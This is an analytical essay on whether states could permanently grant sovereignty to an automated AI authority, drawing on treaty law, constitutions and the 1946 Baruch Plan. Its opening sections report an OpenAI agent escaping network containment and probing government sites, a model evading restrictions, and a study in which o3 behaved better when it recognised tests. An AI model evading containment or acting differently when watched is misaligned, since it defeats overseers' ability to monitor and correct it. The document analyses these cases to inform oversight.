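On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent was doing a training task that required it to search an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the network restrictions and asked a public chatbot a question. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed.

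OpenAI admitted that its safety case for this work "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) notes that this was the second halt in three months and that OpenAI expected to have to pause again.

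OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the arrangements that followed. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, frontier models now train without an internet connection, behind several independent barriers that OpenAI's strongest models continually try to breach. A model must pass one safety review before staff can use it outside research and another before release. A central control room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whatever program the researcher is running. The output also stops if the control room goes down.

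The company noticed the failure quickly and fixed it, which a government could find somewhat reassuring, but people could fix it only because they still controlled the machine. OpenAI holds that alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm during research, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring at that stage, and more on alignment once a model has wider access. An authority with robots or data centres in every country would have the widest access of all, and nobody could contain it. Its safety would depend almost entirely on alignment, which OpenAI does not trust by itself.

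States that agreed to hand over power once the machine passed its tests would have to define what counts as passing. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, criticizes developers for promising to resume work when risk falls to an "acceptable level" without defining that level. It points out that OpenAI suspended internal use of a model that had got around its restrictions, then restored access weeks later under new monitoring, without a formal standard for doing so.

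### A good record under supervision

A long trial in which people can still overrule the machine is an obvious way to build trust, but even a clean record is limited evidence. If the machine makes 10,000 decisions without a serious error, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its rate of serious errors is below about 1 in 3,300. An authority that made 1,000 decisions a day could then still make about two serious errors a week. This estimate also assumes that the cases after the handover resemble those in the trial.

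A permanent grant would differ from a trial in at least one way, because the machine would no longer be open to correction. Suppose a government thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the machine is sound, a 20 per cent chance that it has ordinary faults, and a 10 per cent chance that it behaves well only while people can correct it. If a trial that would expose nine in ten machines with ordinary faults finds no faults, the chance that the machine is sound rises to about 85 per cent. However long the trial continues, that chance can't rise above 87.5 per cent, because a machine that behaves well only while people can correct it produces the same trial record as a sound one. On these figures, no trial could make a state 90 per cent confident that the machine is sound.

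One experiment gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as withholding information from its user. The rate of these actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model also became better at recognising tests, and it behaved better when it believed it was in one, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use. This shows that a model's good behaviour in a test can depend on its being tested, though it doesn't show that o3 was waiting for power.

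*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a problem that remains even if the machine is not faking. The machine's motivations must carry over safely to new conditions on the "first safety-critical try". Engineers normally learn from early failures, but after an irrevocable handover, people could not correct the machine if it failed its first real trial without supervision. Better interpretability (methods for reading a model's internal workings directly) could help by providing evidence that does not come from the model's behaviour.

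### Six tests for a governing machine

Even a machine that met all five conditions might not be fit to hold authority, because trust in an institution also depends on whether people can question and stop it. Rost examines this in a paper on governance under extreme differences in ability. The paper sets out six requirements and tests each on an existing institution before applying it to a superintelligent authority.

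| Dimension | Requirement | Existing comparison | Result for a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Sentencing software in Wisconsin | Fails; needs new theory |
| Accountability | It must explain itself, and others can penalise it | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | The Roman dictatorship | Depends on technical progress |
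| Non-domination | The governed can effectively contest its power | The European Commission | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | National parliaments' objections to draft EU laws | Fails; better design might repair it |
| Resilience | The wider system survives if it fails | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails; better design might repair it |

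Subsidiarity fails because a very capable authority tends to acquire new tasks. Legislatures may give it more work because it did the first job well, a crisis may lead it to exceed its mandate, or the mandate's limits may be unclear from the start. An authority that bans engineered viruses, for instance, might soon have a say over hospitals and farms. Rost thinks independent reviewers who enforce explicit limits could help. Resilience fails because a single machine is a single point of failure. Several machines that check one another might fix this, but they would have to stay independent, unlike the two AIs that colluded to create Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*.

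The failure of legitimacy is harder to repair. Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack the tools to see the machine's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they could see all of it and still not understand it. Interpretability research may fix opacity. If the reasoning is incomprehensible, citizens can't judge whether the reasons for a decision are acceptable, and existing theories of legitimacy offer no substitute for that judgement. It would also be hard to justify the machine's authority by its results. If thirty years passed without a war, nobody could easily tell whether the machine had prevented one. A machine that understood the measure of success better than its overseers could also shape that measure.

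Rost argues that people's means of controlling such a machine weaken together. To see why this matters, suppose an institution has three checks and each misses one serious abuse in ten. If they fail independently, only one abuse in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three depend on overseers understanding the institution, and the overseers don't, the same abuse can get past them all.

Critics could object that Rost took the requirements from democratic theory, so a machine that nobody can understand was bound to fail them. Rost replies that human institutions get mixed results on the same requirements. This only partly answers the objection, because the verdict on legitimacy still follows closely from the assumption that people cannot understand the machine's reasoning. The verdict therefore applies much more to something like the AI Nanny than to a chip that measures the size of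 a training run. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman favour limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits might keep Rost's checks working, but they would have to bind every developer, since an enforcer kept less capable than its rivals could not restrain them.

An irrevocable grant would do worse than the case Rost examines, in which people can override or dissolve the authority, must renew its mandate periodically, and can assume that it is at least trying to do its job. A permanent authority would have no renewal and no override, so it would fail on corrigibility by design, whatever engineers achieve. Rost's historical comparison is the Roman dictator, who took full power in an emergency but for six months at most, and one such dictator, Cincinnatus, resigned after sixteen days.

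### The benevolent master

Republican political philosophers would object to the machine even if it worked exactly as promised and never treated anyone unjustly. Philip Pettit, whose account Rost uses, defines freedom as the absence of domination, and domination as another's uncontrolled capacity to interfere in one's life at will. A slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never gives an order, because the master could. By this standard, a machine dominates states if they can't contest it, however well it behaves.

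A defender of the grant can reply that people already live under rules they did not choose and cannot revoke on their own, such as the constitution and criminal law of the country they were born in. If living under such rules is compatible with freedom, living under a permanent rule against war might be too.

Pettit asks that citizens have "equally shared control" over those who hold power, which is consistent with the reply's correct point that freedom does not require a personal veto. Voters who cannot repeal a law alone can join together to change the government, and people whose government ignores them can sometimes overthrow it. An irrevocable grant backed by force removes both possibilities.

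The reply is stronger for a weak state. A middle power that depends on one superpower's AI and another's restraint is already subject to powers it cannot contest, alone or with its neighbours. If an automated authority also bound the superpowers and applied a narrow public rule with little discretion, that state might become less dominated, though it would still not be free in Pettit's sense. A self-governing great power would not get this benefit and would lose much more.

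Letting the parties withdraw collectively but not individually would largely meet the republican objection, because it would give states the kind of shared control that citizens have over their laws. But Rost doubts that people could keep the practical means to switch off a machine far more capable than they are.

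## Check whether a state can bind itself for ever in law

A government that completely trusted an automated authority would still need the legal power to hand over sovereignty permanently, and the transfer would have to bind later governments. International law lets a state give away almost any power by treaty, but offers few ways to stop the state from taking it back. National constitutions often set stricter limits on what a government may give away.

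### Limiting sovereignty by using it

In March 1921, Germany refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* carry munitions for Poland through the Kiel Canal, which the Treaty of Versailles had opened to ships of every nation at peace with Germany. Germany argued that letting the ship through would breach its neutrality in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia, and that neutrality was too essential a part of its sovereignty to renounce in advance. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, rejected this argument in 1923. It held that a state does not abandon its sovereignty by promising to do or not do something, because the right to make such promises "is an attribute of State sovereignty". The court also mentioned the rules for the Suez and Panama canals as partial restrictions meant to be perpetual.

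*Clinching the Concept of Sovereignty*, a paper on the case, describes this reasoning as a way around the tension between international rules and sovereignty. The reasoning works better for a canal than for a transfer of the treaty-making power itself, because Germany could still make treaties afterwards, including one to change the canal's status. The United Nations' *Law of Treaties* (1952) notes that protected states, whose protector acted for them abroad, usually could not make treaties of their own. If a machine held that power for a state, the state might have no lawful way to join others in ending the arrangement.

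The same court considered the loss of independence more directly when Germany and Austria planned a customs union. Austria had promised after the First World War not to alienate its independence without the consent of the League of Nations Council. The Permanent Court of International Justice's *Customs Régime between Germany and Austria* (1931) defines alienation as any voluntary act by which Austria would lose its independence or subordinate its sovereign will to that of another power or group of powers. The customs union did not meet this definition, because Austria would keep its own government and could denounce the treaty after three years. The court still ruled against the union by eight votes to seven, finding that it threatened the economic independence Austria had promised to protect in a separate agreement.

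A state would have no right to denounce a permanent grant to an automated authority, so whether the grant counted as alienation would depend on whether the machine merely carried out the law or imposed its own decisions. *Individual Opinion by M. Anzilotti* holds that an independent state has no authority above it except international law, and that even very burdensome obligations leave it independent as long as they do not put it under another state's legal authority. By this test, a state whose chips applied fixed treaty limits would probably still be independent. It would be much harder to call a state independent under an AI Nanny, which would decide for itself what its broad goals required.

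Neither view makes it unlawful in general for a state to alienate its independence. Austria needed permission only because it had promised to ask for it. Anzilotti wrote that under ordinary international law every country is free to renounce its independence and even its existence.

### A treaty with no way out

Suppose twenty states sign a treaty that creates an automated authority and transfers their armed forces to it, but the treaty has no clause on leaving. The main rules that would apply are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980 with 119 parties. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Four of its articles matter most here. This section uses the text that Britain's foreign ministry, now the FCDO, published in 1980.

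Article 52 makes a treaty void if it was obtained by a threat or use of force that violates the United Nations Charter. If a state bombed its rival's data centres until the rival signed, the treaty would therefore be void. The rival's later silence would not make it valid, because the article under which states lose some objections by acquiescing does not cover this one. But a state that signs because it fears a rival's growing lead has not been threatened in this sense. Economic pressure probably doesn't count either. Some governments at the Vienna conference wanted to include it, but settled for a separate declaration condemning it. So if a superpower threatened to cut off a middle power's access to AI models unless it joined, the treaty would probably still be valid.

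Article 54 allows a state to leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Even a treaty that described itself as eternal could end by unanimous consent, but that would be difficult to get. If each of the twenty parties had an independent 95 per cent chance of consenting, the chance of all twenty consenting would be only about 36 per cent. If the parties wanted a majority to be able to shut the authority down, as in the earlier calculation for revocable grants, they would have to write that into the treaty.

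**Article 56** covers treaties with no exit clause. A party may withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, explains that this was an uneasy compromise. Humphrey Waldock, one of the lawyers who prepared the convention, had proposed that states could leave alliances and international organisations but not treaties for disarmament or maintaining peace. A treaty creating an automated authority could belong in both groups, since the authority would disarm its members and might also be an international organisation. A state that wanted to leave would emphasise that it was an organisation, but this argument would fail if the negotiating record showed that the drafters had left out an exit clause to prevent withdrawal.

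**Article 62** covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks the most likely example for an AI treaty is a non-member state gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But a tribunal could find that the parties had foreseen this, because people had written about it before the parties signed. The same finding would defeat many complaints about a machine that went wrong.

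The leading case suggests that a tribunal would be strict with a state that tried to leave a treaty because circumstances had changed. In 1992 Hungary tried to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia for a system of dams on the Danube, citing political change, the project's reduced economic value and new environmental knowledge. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 1997. *The 25th Anniversary of the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Case* (Binder, 2022) concludes that the doctrine of fundamental change of circumstances is of very limited use in dealing with environmental concerns. A state that learned something new about AI safety after signing would face the same difficulty.

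Other articles help a little more. If one founding state had hidden an advantage in the machine, the others could plead fraud under Article 49. A state that had misunderstood the machine's basic design could plead error under Article 48, unless the circumstances had put it on notice of a possible mistake, as the published work on misalignment arguably does. Article 60 lets states respond to a serious breach by another party, but the machine, like Hobbes's sovereign, would not be a party.

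### Binding people who are not yet born

Self-determination is the right of a people to decide its own political status. The preamble of the United Nations convention names it among the principles of international law. Article 53 makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, which is a rule that states cannot set aside even by agreement. The International Law Commission included self-determination in its 2022 list of such norms. If a permanent grant of sovereignty violated this right, it would be void from the start, even if the government had signed it freely.

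The argument that it does so rests on who holds the right. A people outlasts any government or generation, so if the right belongs to the people, those alive today cannot use it up. Thomas Jefferson took a similar idea to an extreme in a 1789 letter to James Madison, using mortality tables to argue that every constitution and law should expire after nineteen years. Madison replied that the living also inherit benefits, such as improvements made by the dead, and may owe something in return. His reply is relevant to an automated authority because a lasting peace would be such a benefit.

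Existing law does not go nearly as far as Jefferson. A 1960 General Assembly resolution on colonies let a people choose full integration with an independent state, provided that they voted with full knowledge of the change. Later generations then have no general right to secede. For free association, a looser tie, the resolution requires that the people remain free to change the arrangement by democratic means. A permanent grant is final, like integration, but people who join another state can usually vote in it. If a machine had no amendment procedure, its subjects could not change its rules by any vote.

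The argument can also be used against withdrawal. North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, although the covenant has no exit clause. According to Helfer, the UN's Human Rights Committee concluded that no state could leave, partly because the rights belong to the people living in its territory and a change of government cannot remove them. Supporters of an automated authority could say the same about a right to live in peace. But the covenant protects people's power over their own government, and a permanent grant of sovereignty would reduce that power.

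No court has decided whether self-determination forbids a state from permanently granting sovereignty to an automated authority. The objection that it does would be strongest if a government signed the treaty without a popular vote and the treaty gave later generations no collective way to change it. An informed referendum would weaken the complaint about the missing vote, but not the complaint that later generations are bound.

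### What constitutions allow

Germany's constitution would block the grant most clearly. In its 2009 judgment on the Treaty of Lisbon, which reformed the European Union, the German Constitutional Court allowed Germany to ratify the treaty but set limits on what ordinary ratification could do. Parliament may transfer powers to a union of sovereign states, but it may not let that union enlarge its own powers. Neither the union nor its other members may prevent a state from leaving. Before Germany could give up its statehood to join a European federation, the German people would have to decide directly to replace their constitution. The judgment also preserved parliament's right to approve armed deployments, and an authority that responded automatically to aggression could not wait for that approval. The German parliament could probably accept a narrow treaty on chips, but not Consensus-1.

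In Britain, the traditional rule is that no parliament can bind its successors, so a later parliament could repeal any statute that gave effect to the grant. In 1800 Parliament declared that the churches of England and Ireland would remain united "for ever", and in 1869 it separated them. The rule has practical limits, though. In 1935 Britain's highest court for imperial appeals accepted that Parliament could in theory repeal the section of the 1931 statute that had given Canada its legislative freedom, but said that this theory had "no relation to realities". Parliament might likewise keep the legal power to take sovereignty back from an automated authority and be unable to use it in practice.

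The United States limits delegation only loosely. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has let Congress delegate power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. The court has struck down statutes for failing this test in only one year, 1935, and it upheld another broad delegation in 2025. An order to enforce a precise arms limit might pass, but an order to promote general human welfare would be more vulnerable. Delegation to a body outside the American government raises further doubts. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as binding domestic law, partly because doing so might be unconstitutional. Americans could amend their constitution to permit a grant, but they could later amend it again to withdraw permission.

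None of these domestic rules automatically releases a state from a treaty. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, a state can rely on its own law only if its consent manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule about its power to make treaties. If a German government ignored the Lisbon judgment, its successors might be able to use this exception. A change of mind in the British parliament would not qualify, and repealing the statute would put Britain in breach of the treaty.

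### A permanent limitation that ended

In *Costa v ENEL* (1964), the European Court of Justice ruled that the law of the European Economic Community prevails over later national statutes. It reasoned that member states had accepted "a permanent limitation of their sovereign rights" by transferring powers to the Community. The case arose after Italy nationalised its electricity industry. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer, refused to pay a small electricity bill and argued that the nationalisation violated the treaty that had created the Community.

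The treaty had no end date or exit clause at the time. The Treaty of Lisbon added an exit clause in 2009, now Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union. A member may decide to leave under its own constitutional rules, and its membership ends two years after it gives notice unless the parties agree on another date. Britain voted to leave in 2016, gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020, after 47 years of membership.

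Brexit is consistent with the court's 1964 ruling, because the limitation was permanent in the sense that a member could not pass contrary laws whenever it liked and remain in good standing. Britain could leave because it still had its own parliament, courts, civil service and armed forces, and because the Union had no force to hold it. Leaving still took three and a half years of negotiation and domestic conflict.

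### Exit terms in existing treaties

Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties for features that might be useful in an agreement limiting AI. None of them lists criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most of their exit terms cover a state that wants to leave before then.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years | 2 years, ending the treaty for everyone | Japan |
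| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, then extended indefinitely | 3 months | North Korea, disputed |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
| Ozone convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | No end date | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Nobody |
| START (1991) | 15 years | 6 months | Nobody |
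| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months, longer during a war | Nobody |

The table corrects one figure, since Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose Article X says three.

Exit clauses are common in treaties generally. Helfer cites a study of 142 treaties in which 60 per cent had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. Between 1945 and 2004, states withdrew from multilateral treaties 1,546 times, but those withdrawals affected only 191 of 5,416 treaties. A right to leave does not usually cause a treaty to collapse, which weakens the case for making a grant irrevocable. However, a state would have more to gain by leaving an agreement that restricted its most powerful weapons than by leaving most of those treaties.

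Finke proposes a limit on the computing power used to train AI, like the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. The limit would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

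Finke bases the notice period on construction times. He imagines a state outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to match the leading members and starting to build a data centre. The fastest such facility to date took about four months to build, so a four-month notice period would let members withdraw in time to stay ahead. If no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw. A fixed term also has a drawback, because companies that expect the limit to lapse can spend its last year preparing for a sprint.

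Four months might suit a limit on training, since a departing state would still have its engineers, its companies and most of its chips. But it would give a state that had disbanded its army little time to rebuild it, and the treaty would have to let such a state begin rearming while still a member. The other parties could easily mistake the rearming for preparation to attack.

### North Korea's disputed exit

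North Korea's case shows that an exit clause settles little when the parties disagree about its use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. In March 1993 North Korea gave the required three months' notice, then suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal, citing hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It claimed that only one day of the old notice remained, so the withdrawal would take effect the next day.

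The withdrawal raised two legal questions. The first was whether North Korea could resume its notice period ten years after suspending it, or had to give a new three months' notice. The second was whether anyone could challenge its reasons for withdrawing. The clause leaves that decision to the withdrawing state, which Helfer notes has produced extensive debate. Many parties have never recognised the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea to be in violation of the treaty, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

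Governments have left this disagreement unresolved for more than twenty years. An automated authority could not do that, because it would have to treat the departing state as either a member or an outsider. If it accepted whatever reasons a state gave, members could leave at will, but if it judged those reasons itself, it would be deciding whether its own power had ended. The parties could give the decision to a court or a members' vote, but they would have to arrange this in advance and train the machine to accept the result.

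### What law cannot undo

Every legally permanent arrangement in these cases had some way out. The law could make leaving slow or expensive, but other people had to decide whether to enforce those rules.

Physical permanence removes that last choice. Suppose the twenty states unanimously end their treaty after the machine has taken control of their armed forces. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention releases them from further obligations to one another, but they would still not control their weapons. If a court instead found the treaty void, Article 69 would let each party require the others to restore the earlier position as far as possible, but the other governments might be unable to comply even if they were willing. The judgment would bind the states before the court, but the machine would obey it only if its specification required it to and it followed that specification.

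An exit clause for an automated authority therefore has to work in the machine as well as in the treaty. The machine's specification would have to name the body that can end the grant, and the parties would have to keep a way to stop the machine without its cooperation, such as control over its power supply or replacement chips.

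## Compare cases in which states gave up sovereignty for security, or refused

Even if a government could lawfully give up its sovereignty permanently, it would still have to want to. No state has given sovereignty to a machine, so the closest evidence comes from states that considered giving powers to one another or to an international body. The European Union is one example, although its members kept their armies. The most instructive example is the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority, because the only country with atomic bombs was offering to give them up.

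### An owner for the world's uranium

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, US Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee to study the international control of atomic energy. His deputy Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal led it, and a panel under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did most of the drafting. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) holds that the danger of atomic war will remain very great as long as nations compete in atomic energy. Oppenheimer's panel did not think inspectors alone could remove the danger, because making fuel for a power station and making it for a bomb involve the same steps until a late stage.

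The committee therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run every activity that could lead to a bomb, and license others to do safer work, such as operating small research reactors. If anyone else operated a dangerous plant, that alone would be a breach, so inspectors would not have to prove what the plant was for.

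The Authority would spread its plants across many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, all the others would know and could seize the plants on theirs. A member could therefore take back its powers, but not secretly. This made the proposal much easier to reverse than a completed Consensus-1.

The plan also relied on "denaturing", which meant adding another isotope to nuclear fuel so that it could run a power station but not explode. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the American bomb project, soon called this impractical. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that later experience has not supported the idea. An AI treaty that depended on tamper-proof chips before engineers had perfected them would carry a similar risk.

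### Punishment without a veto

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the committee. He left mining and refining mostly to private companies and, more importantly, added penalties. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, the committee had deliberately said nothing about enforcement to avoid suggesting that it mistrusted the Soviet Union.

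In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of 14 June 1946, Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. He wanted to end the veto that permanent members of the Security Council held over such punishment, though only in atomic matters, because "the bomb does not wait upon debate." He estimated that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants could make a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Supporters of automated enforcement also argue that debate takes too long, but Baruch would have left the decision to governments.

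Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered because, if a great power broke the treaty, the other parties could respond as they chose, up to declaring war, whether or not the Council had voted. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant. They suggest that Baruch may have left himself little room to compromise by telling Americans that removing it was essential. Abolishing a veto changes who may authorise punishing a great power, but doesn't make punishing that power less dangerous.

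### Who would give up what first

The United States had bombs, factories and know-how to lose, while the Soviet Union had little to lose except secrecy. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, wrote that the Soviets' only two cards were American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium.

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to give up both of its bargaining advantages early. One of the Authority's first jobs would have been to survey the world's uranium and thorium, which would have brought foreign geologists into Soviet territory. The United States would have stopped making bombs and disposed of its stock only once the control system was fully working, and Baruch set no date for that. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had already reassured Americans that their country would still be ahead in atomic weapons if the transition broke down partway through.

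If the plan had collapsed just after the survey, the United States would still have had its bombs and would also have known where to find Soviet mines and plants. The Soviet Union would have learned some American theory, which Oppenheimer's panel thought might save a rival programme about a year, or possibly no time at all. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have abandoned the process partway through with little loss.

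The staged replacement in *AI 2027* avoids this problem because both countries convert the same kind of asset at the same pace. The United States and the Soviet Union could not do that in 1946, because only the United States had atomic bombs. The exchange was also harder because it involved information, which a state cannot take back if the deal fails. A leading AI state and a lagging one would have the same difficulty if the lagging state had to open its laboratories in the first stage and the leader could keep its chips until the last.

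### The Soviet reply and the vote

On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. The parties would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and legislate within six months to punish violations, according to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. The Security Council would oversee the agreement and keep its veto. Gromyko's proposal was at least as one-sided as Baruch's plan, because it would have disarmed the United States before anyone had checked what the Soviet Union was building.

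The UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) records Gromyko's objections to the American proposals. He argued that they aimed at a monopoly for one country, postponed a ban indefinitely, and let the United States go on making bombs as a means of political pressure. He also said that giving up unanimity would mean assuming from the start that the great powers would be the ones to cheat. Gromyko accepted that inspectors could take some decisions by majority and that violators should be punished, but the Soviet Union would not let a majority decide to punish it.

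Soviet leaders had other reasons for caution. Inspectors could identify targets for a preventive attack, and opening the country might weaken the regime. The United States and its allies dominated the United Nations. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, predicted that any controlling organisation would be "in reality, probably… American" (quoted in Zaidi and Dafoe).

On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The vote took place in the Commission, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, not in the Security Council, where Zaidi and Dafoe place it.

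The earlier comparison of racing with a handover would have predicted the reverse, because it gives the laggard the most reason to accept and the leader the least. But it assumed that every state would value a secure life under the authority at 0.6. A government that expected its rival to run the authority would value it much less. If the laggard in the safer race valued it at 0.3, it would refuse even a perfect authority, because racing is worth 0.324 to it. Stalin also did not expect the Soviet Union to stay behind, since he had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The United States, for its part, risked little by making its offer, because it would keep its lead until the last stage.

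### Whether either side meant it

Historians disagree about how sincere the American offer was. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the drafters of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan believed it could work. Baruch's sincerity is harder to judge. Many historians think he was weakly committed at best and preferred no agreement to further concessions, since he expected American bombs to dominate for decades. Zaidi and Dafoe trace the harsher view that Baruch designed his plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy" to Shane Maddock's *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010). Truman told reporters on 20 June that he endorsed "all the provisions which are in it" (transcript, Truman Library, 1946), but he lost interest within months as he came to see Soviet policy as too aggressive for concessions.

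Holloway's evidence on the Soviet side comes from cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In November 1946 Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they left out international control, and Stalin let him add permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. Holloway warns against reading this as a step towards agreement, because Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding alternative helped him do so. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

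Even if Truman was completely sincere, his offer asked the Soviet Union to reveal its secrets first and to trust whoever was president when the time came to scrap the bombs. The offer was also weak evidence of American intent, because the United States would have given up little in the early stages whether or not it meant to finish. A government judging a similar proposal for AI can learn more from what the proposer would lose at each stage than from guesses about motives.

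### What the atomic case says about AI

Zaidi and Dafoe's most encouraging finding is that a plan as radical as the Baruch Plan, which proposed international control of atomic energy, became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. They think this can happen when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that ordinary politics has failed, as many did after the Second World War. But much of the support came from officials who put American power first and dropped the plan once it required real concessions.

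Secrecy made the policy worse. Groves controlled most of the information and usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. American officials didn't even know the size of their own arsenal. One war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven. A state that overrates its lead in AI would likewise see little need to bargain.

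Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless doubt that better information would have saved the plan, whose failure they call "overdetermined". Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their state's survival. They suggest that agreement might have required much larger departures from actual history, such as equal military power on both sides or a more accommodating Soviet leadership if Stalin had died early.

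Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) also list ways in which AI differs from atomic energy, most of which make agreement harder. Private companies lead AI's development, outsiders can verify less, and the world has not seen AI destroy a city. A country that can reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons gains little from building more, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being useful. But they thought that the great powers of 2021 knew more about each other and had less directly opposed interests than those of 1946.

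Some people wanted to impose control by force. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum that the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. But the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, it lacked the intelligence to choose targets, and its public was tired of war. A state with a decisive lead in AI might face none of these limits. A rival that accepted its terms would be in Earth's position at the end of *The Day the Earth Stood Still*.

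### An air force for the world

Waqar Zaidi has also written a history of earlier proposals of this kind, *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2023), which Chesterman (2025) reviews in *Silicon Sovereigns*. Between the world wars, British and American internationalists hoped that civil aviation would bind countries together while an international air force kept the peace. In many of the early schemes, this force was in effect one country's air force, usually the proposer's own, under an international flag. In 1933 *The Economist* distrusted French ambitions but still called the case for internationalising aviation "overwhelming".

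Enthusiasm for an international force peaked during the Second World War. At the 1944 Dumbarton Oaks conference, where the main Allies planned the United Nations, the Soviet delegation raised the possibility of creating one. The Soviet Union, which would reject Baruch's plan two years later, expected to have a veto over the new organisation's use of force. The conference settled for national contingents that the Security Council could call on under special agreements.

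Article 43 of the UN Charter required governments to negotiate those agreements "as soon as possible". Chesterman notes that they have never concluded one. Every member had accepted the principle, but each kept its aircraft and left the terms for later. If states signed a treaty for an automated authority but postponed the transfer, it might never happen either.

### France refuses a union

The British government made its offer to France on 16 June 1940, two days after German troops entered Paris. Jean Monnet, a French official in London who later helped found the European Community, had promoted the idea. A joint declaration would have made the two countries "one Franco-British Union", with a single war cabinet, common institutions for defence, foreign and economic policy, and shared citizenship. The text called the union indissoluble. Britain hoped above all to keep the French fleet and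 empire in the war.

Charles de Gaulle read the text over the telephone to the French prime minister, Paul Reynaud, who welcomed it, but most of Reynaud's cabinet in Bordeaux did not. Some ministers suspected that Britain wanted to take over the French colonies and reduce France to a dominion. Marshal Philippe Pétain, who expected Britain to fall as well, reportedly called the plan fusion with a corpse. Reynaud resigned that evening, and Pétain's new government asked Germany for an armistice.

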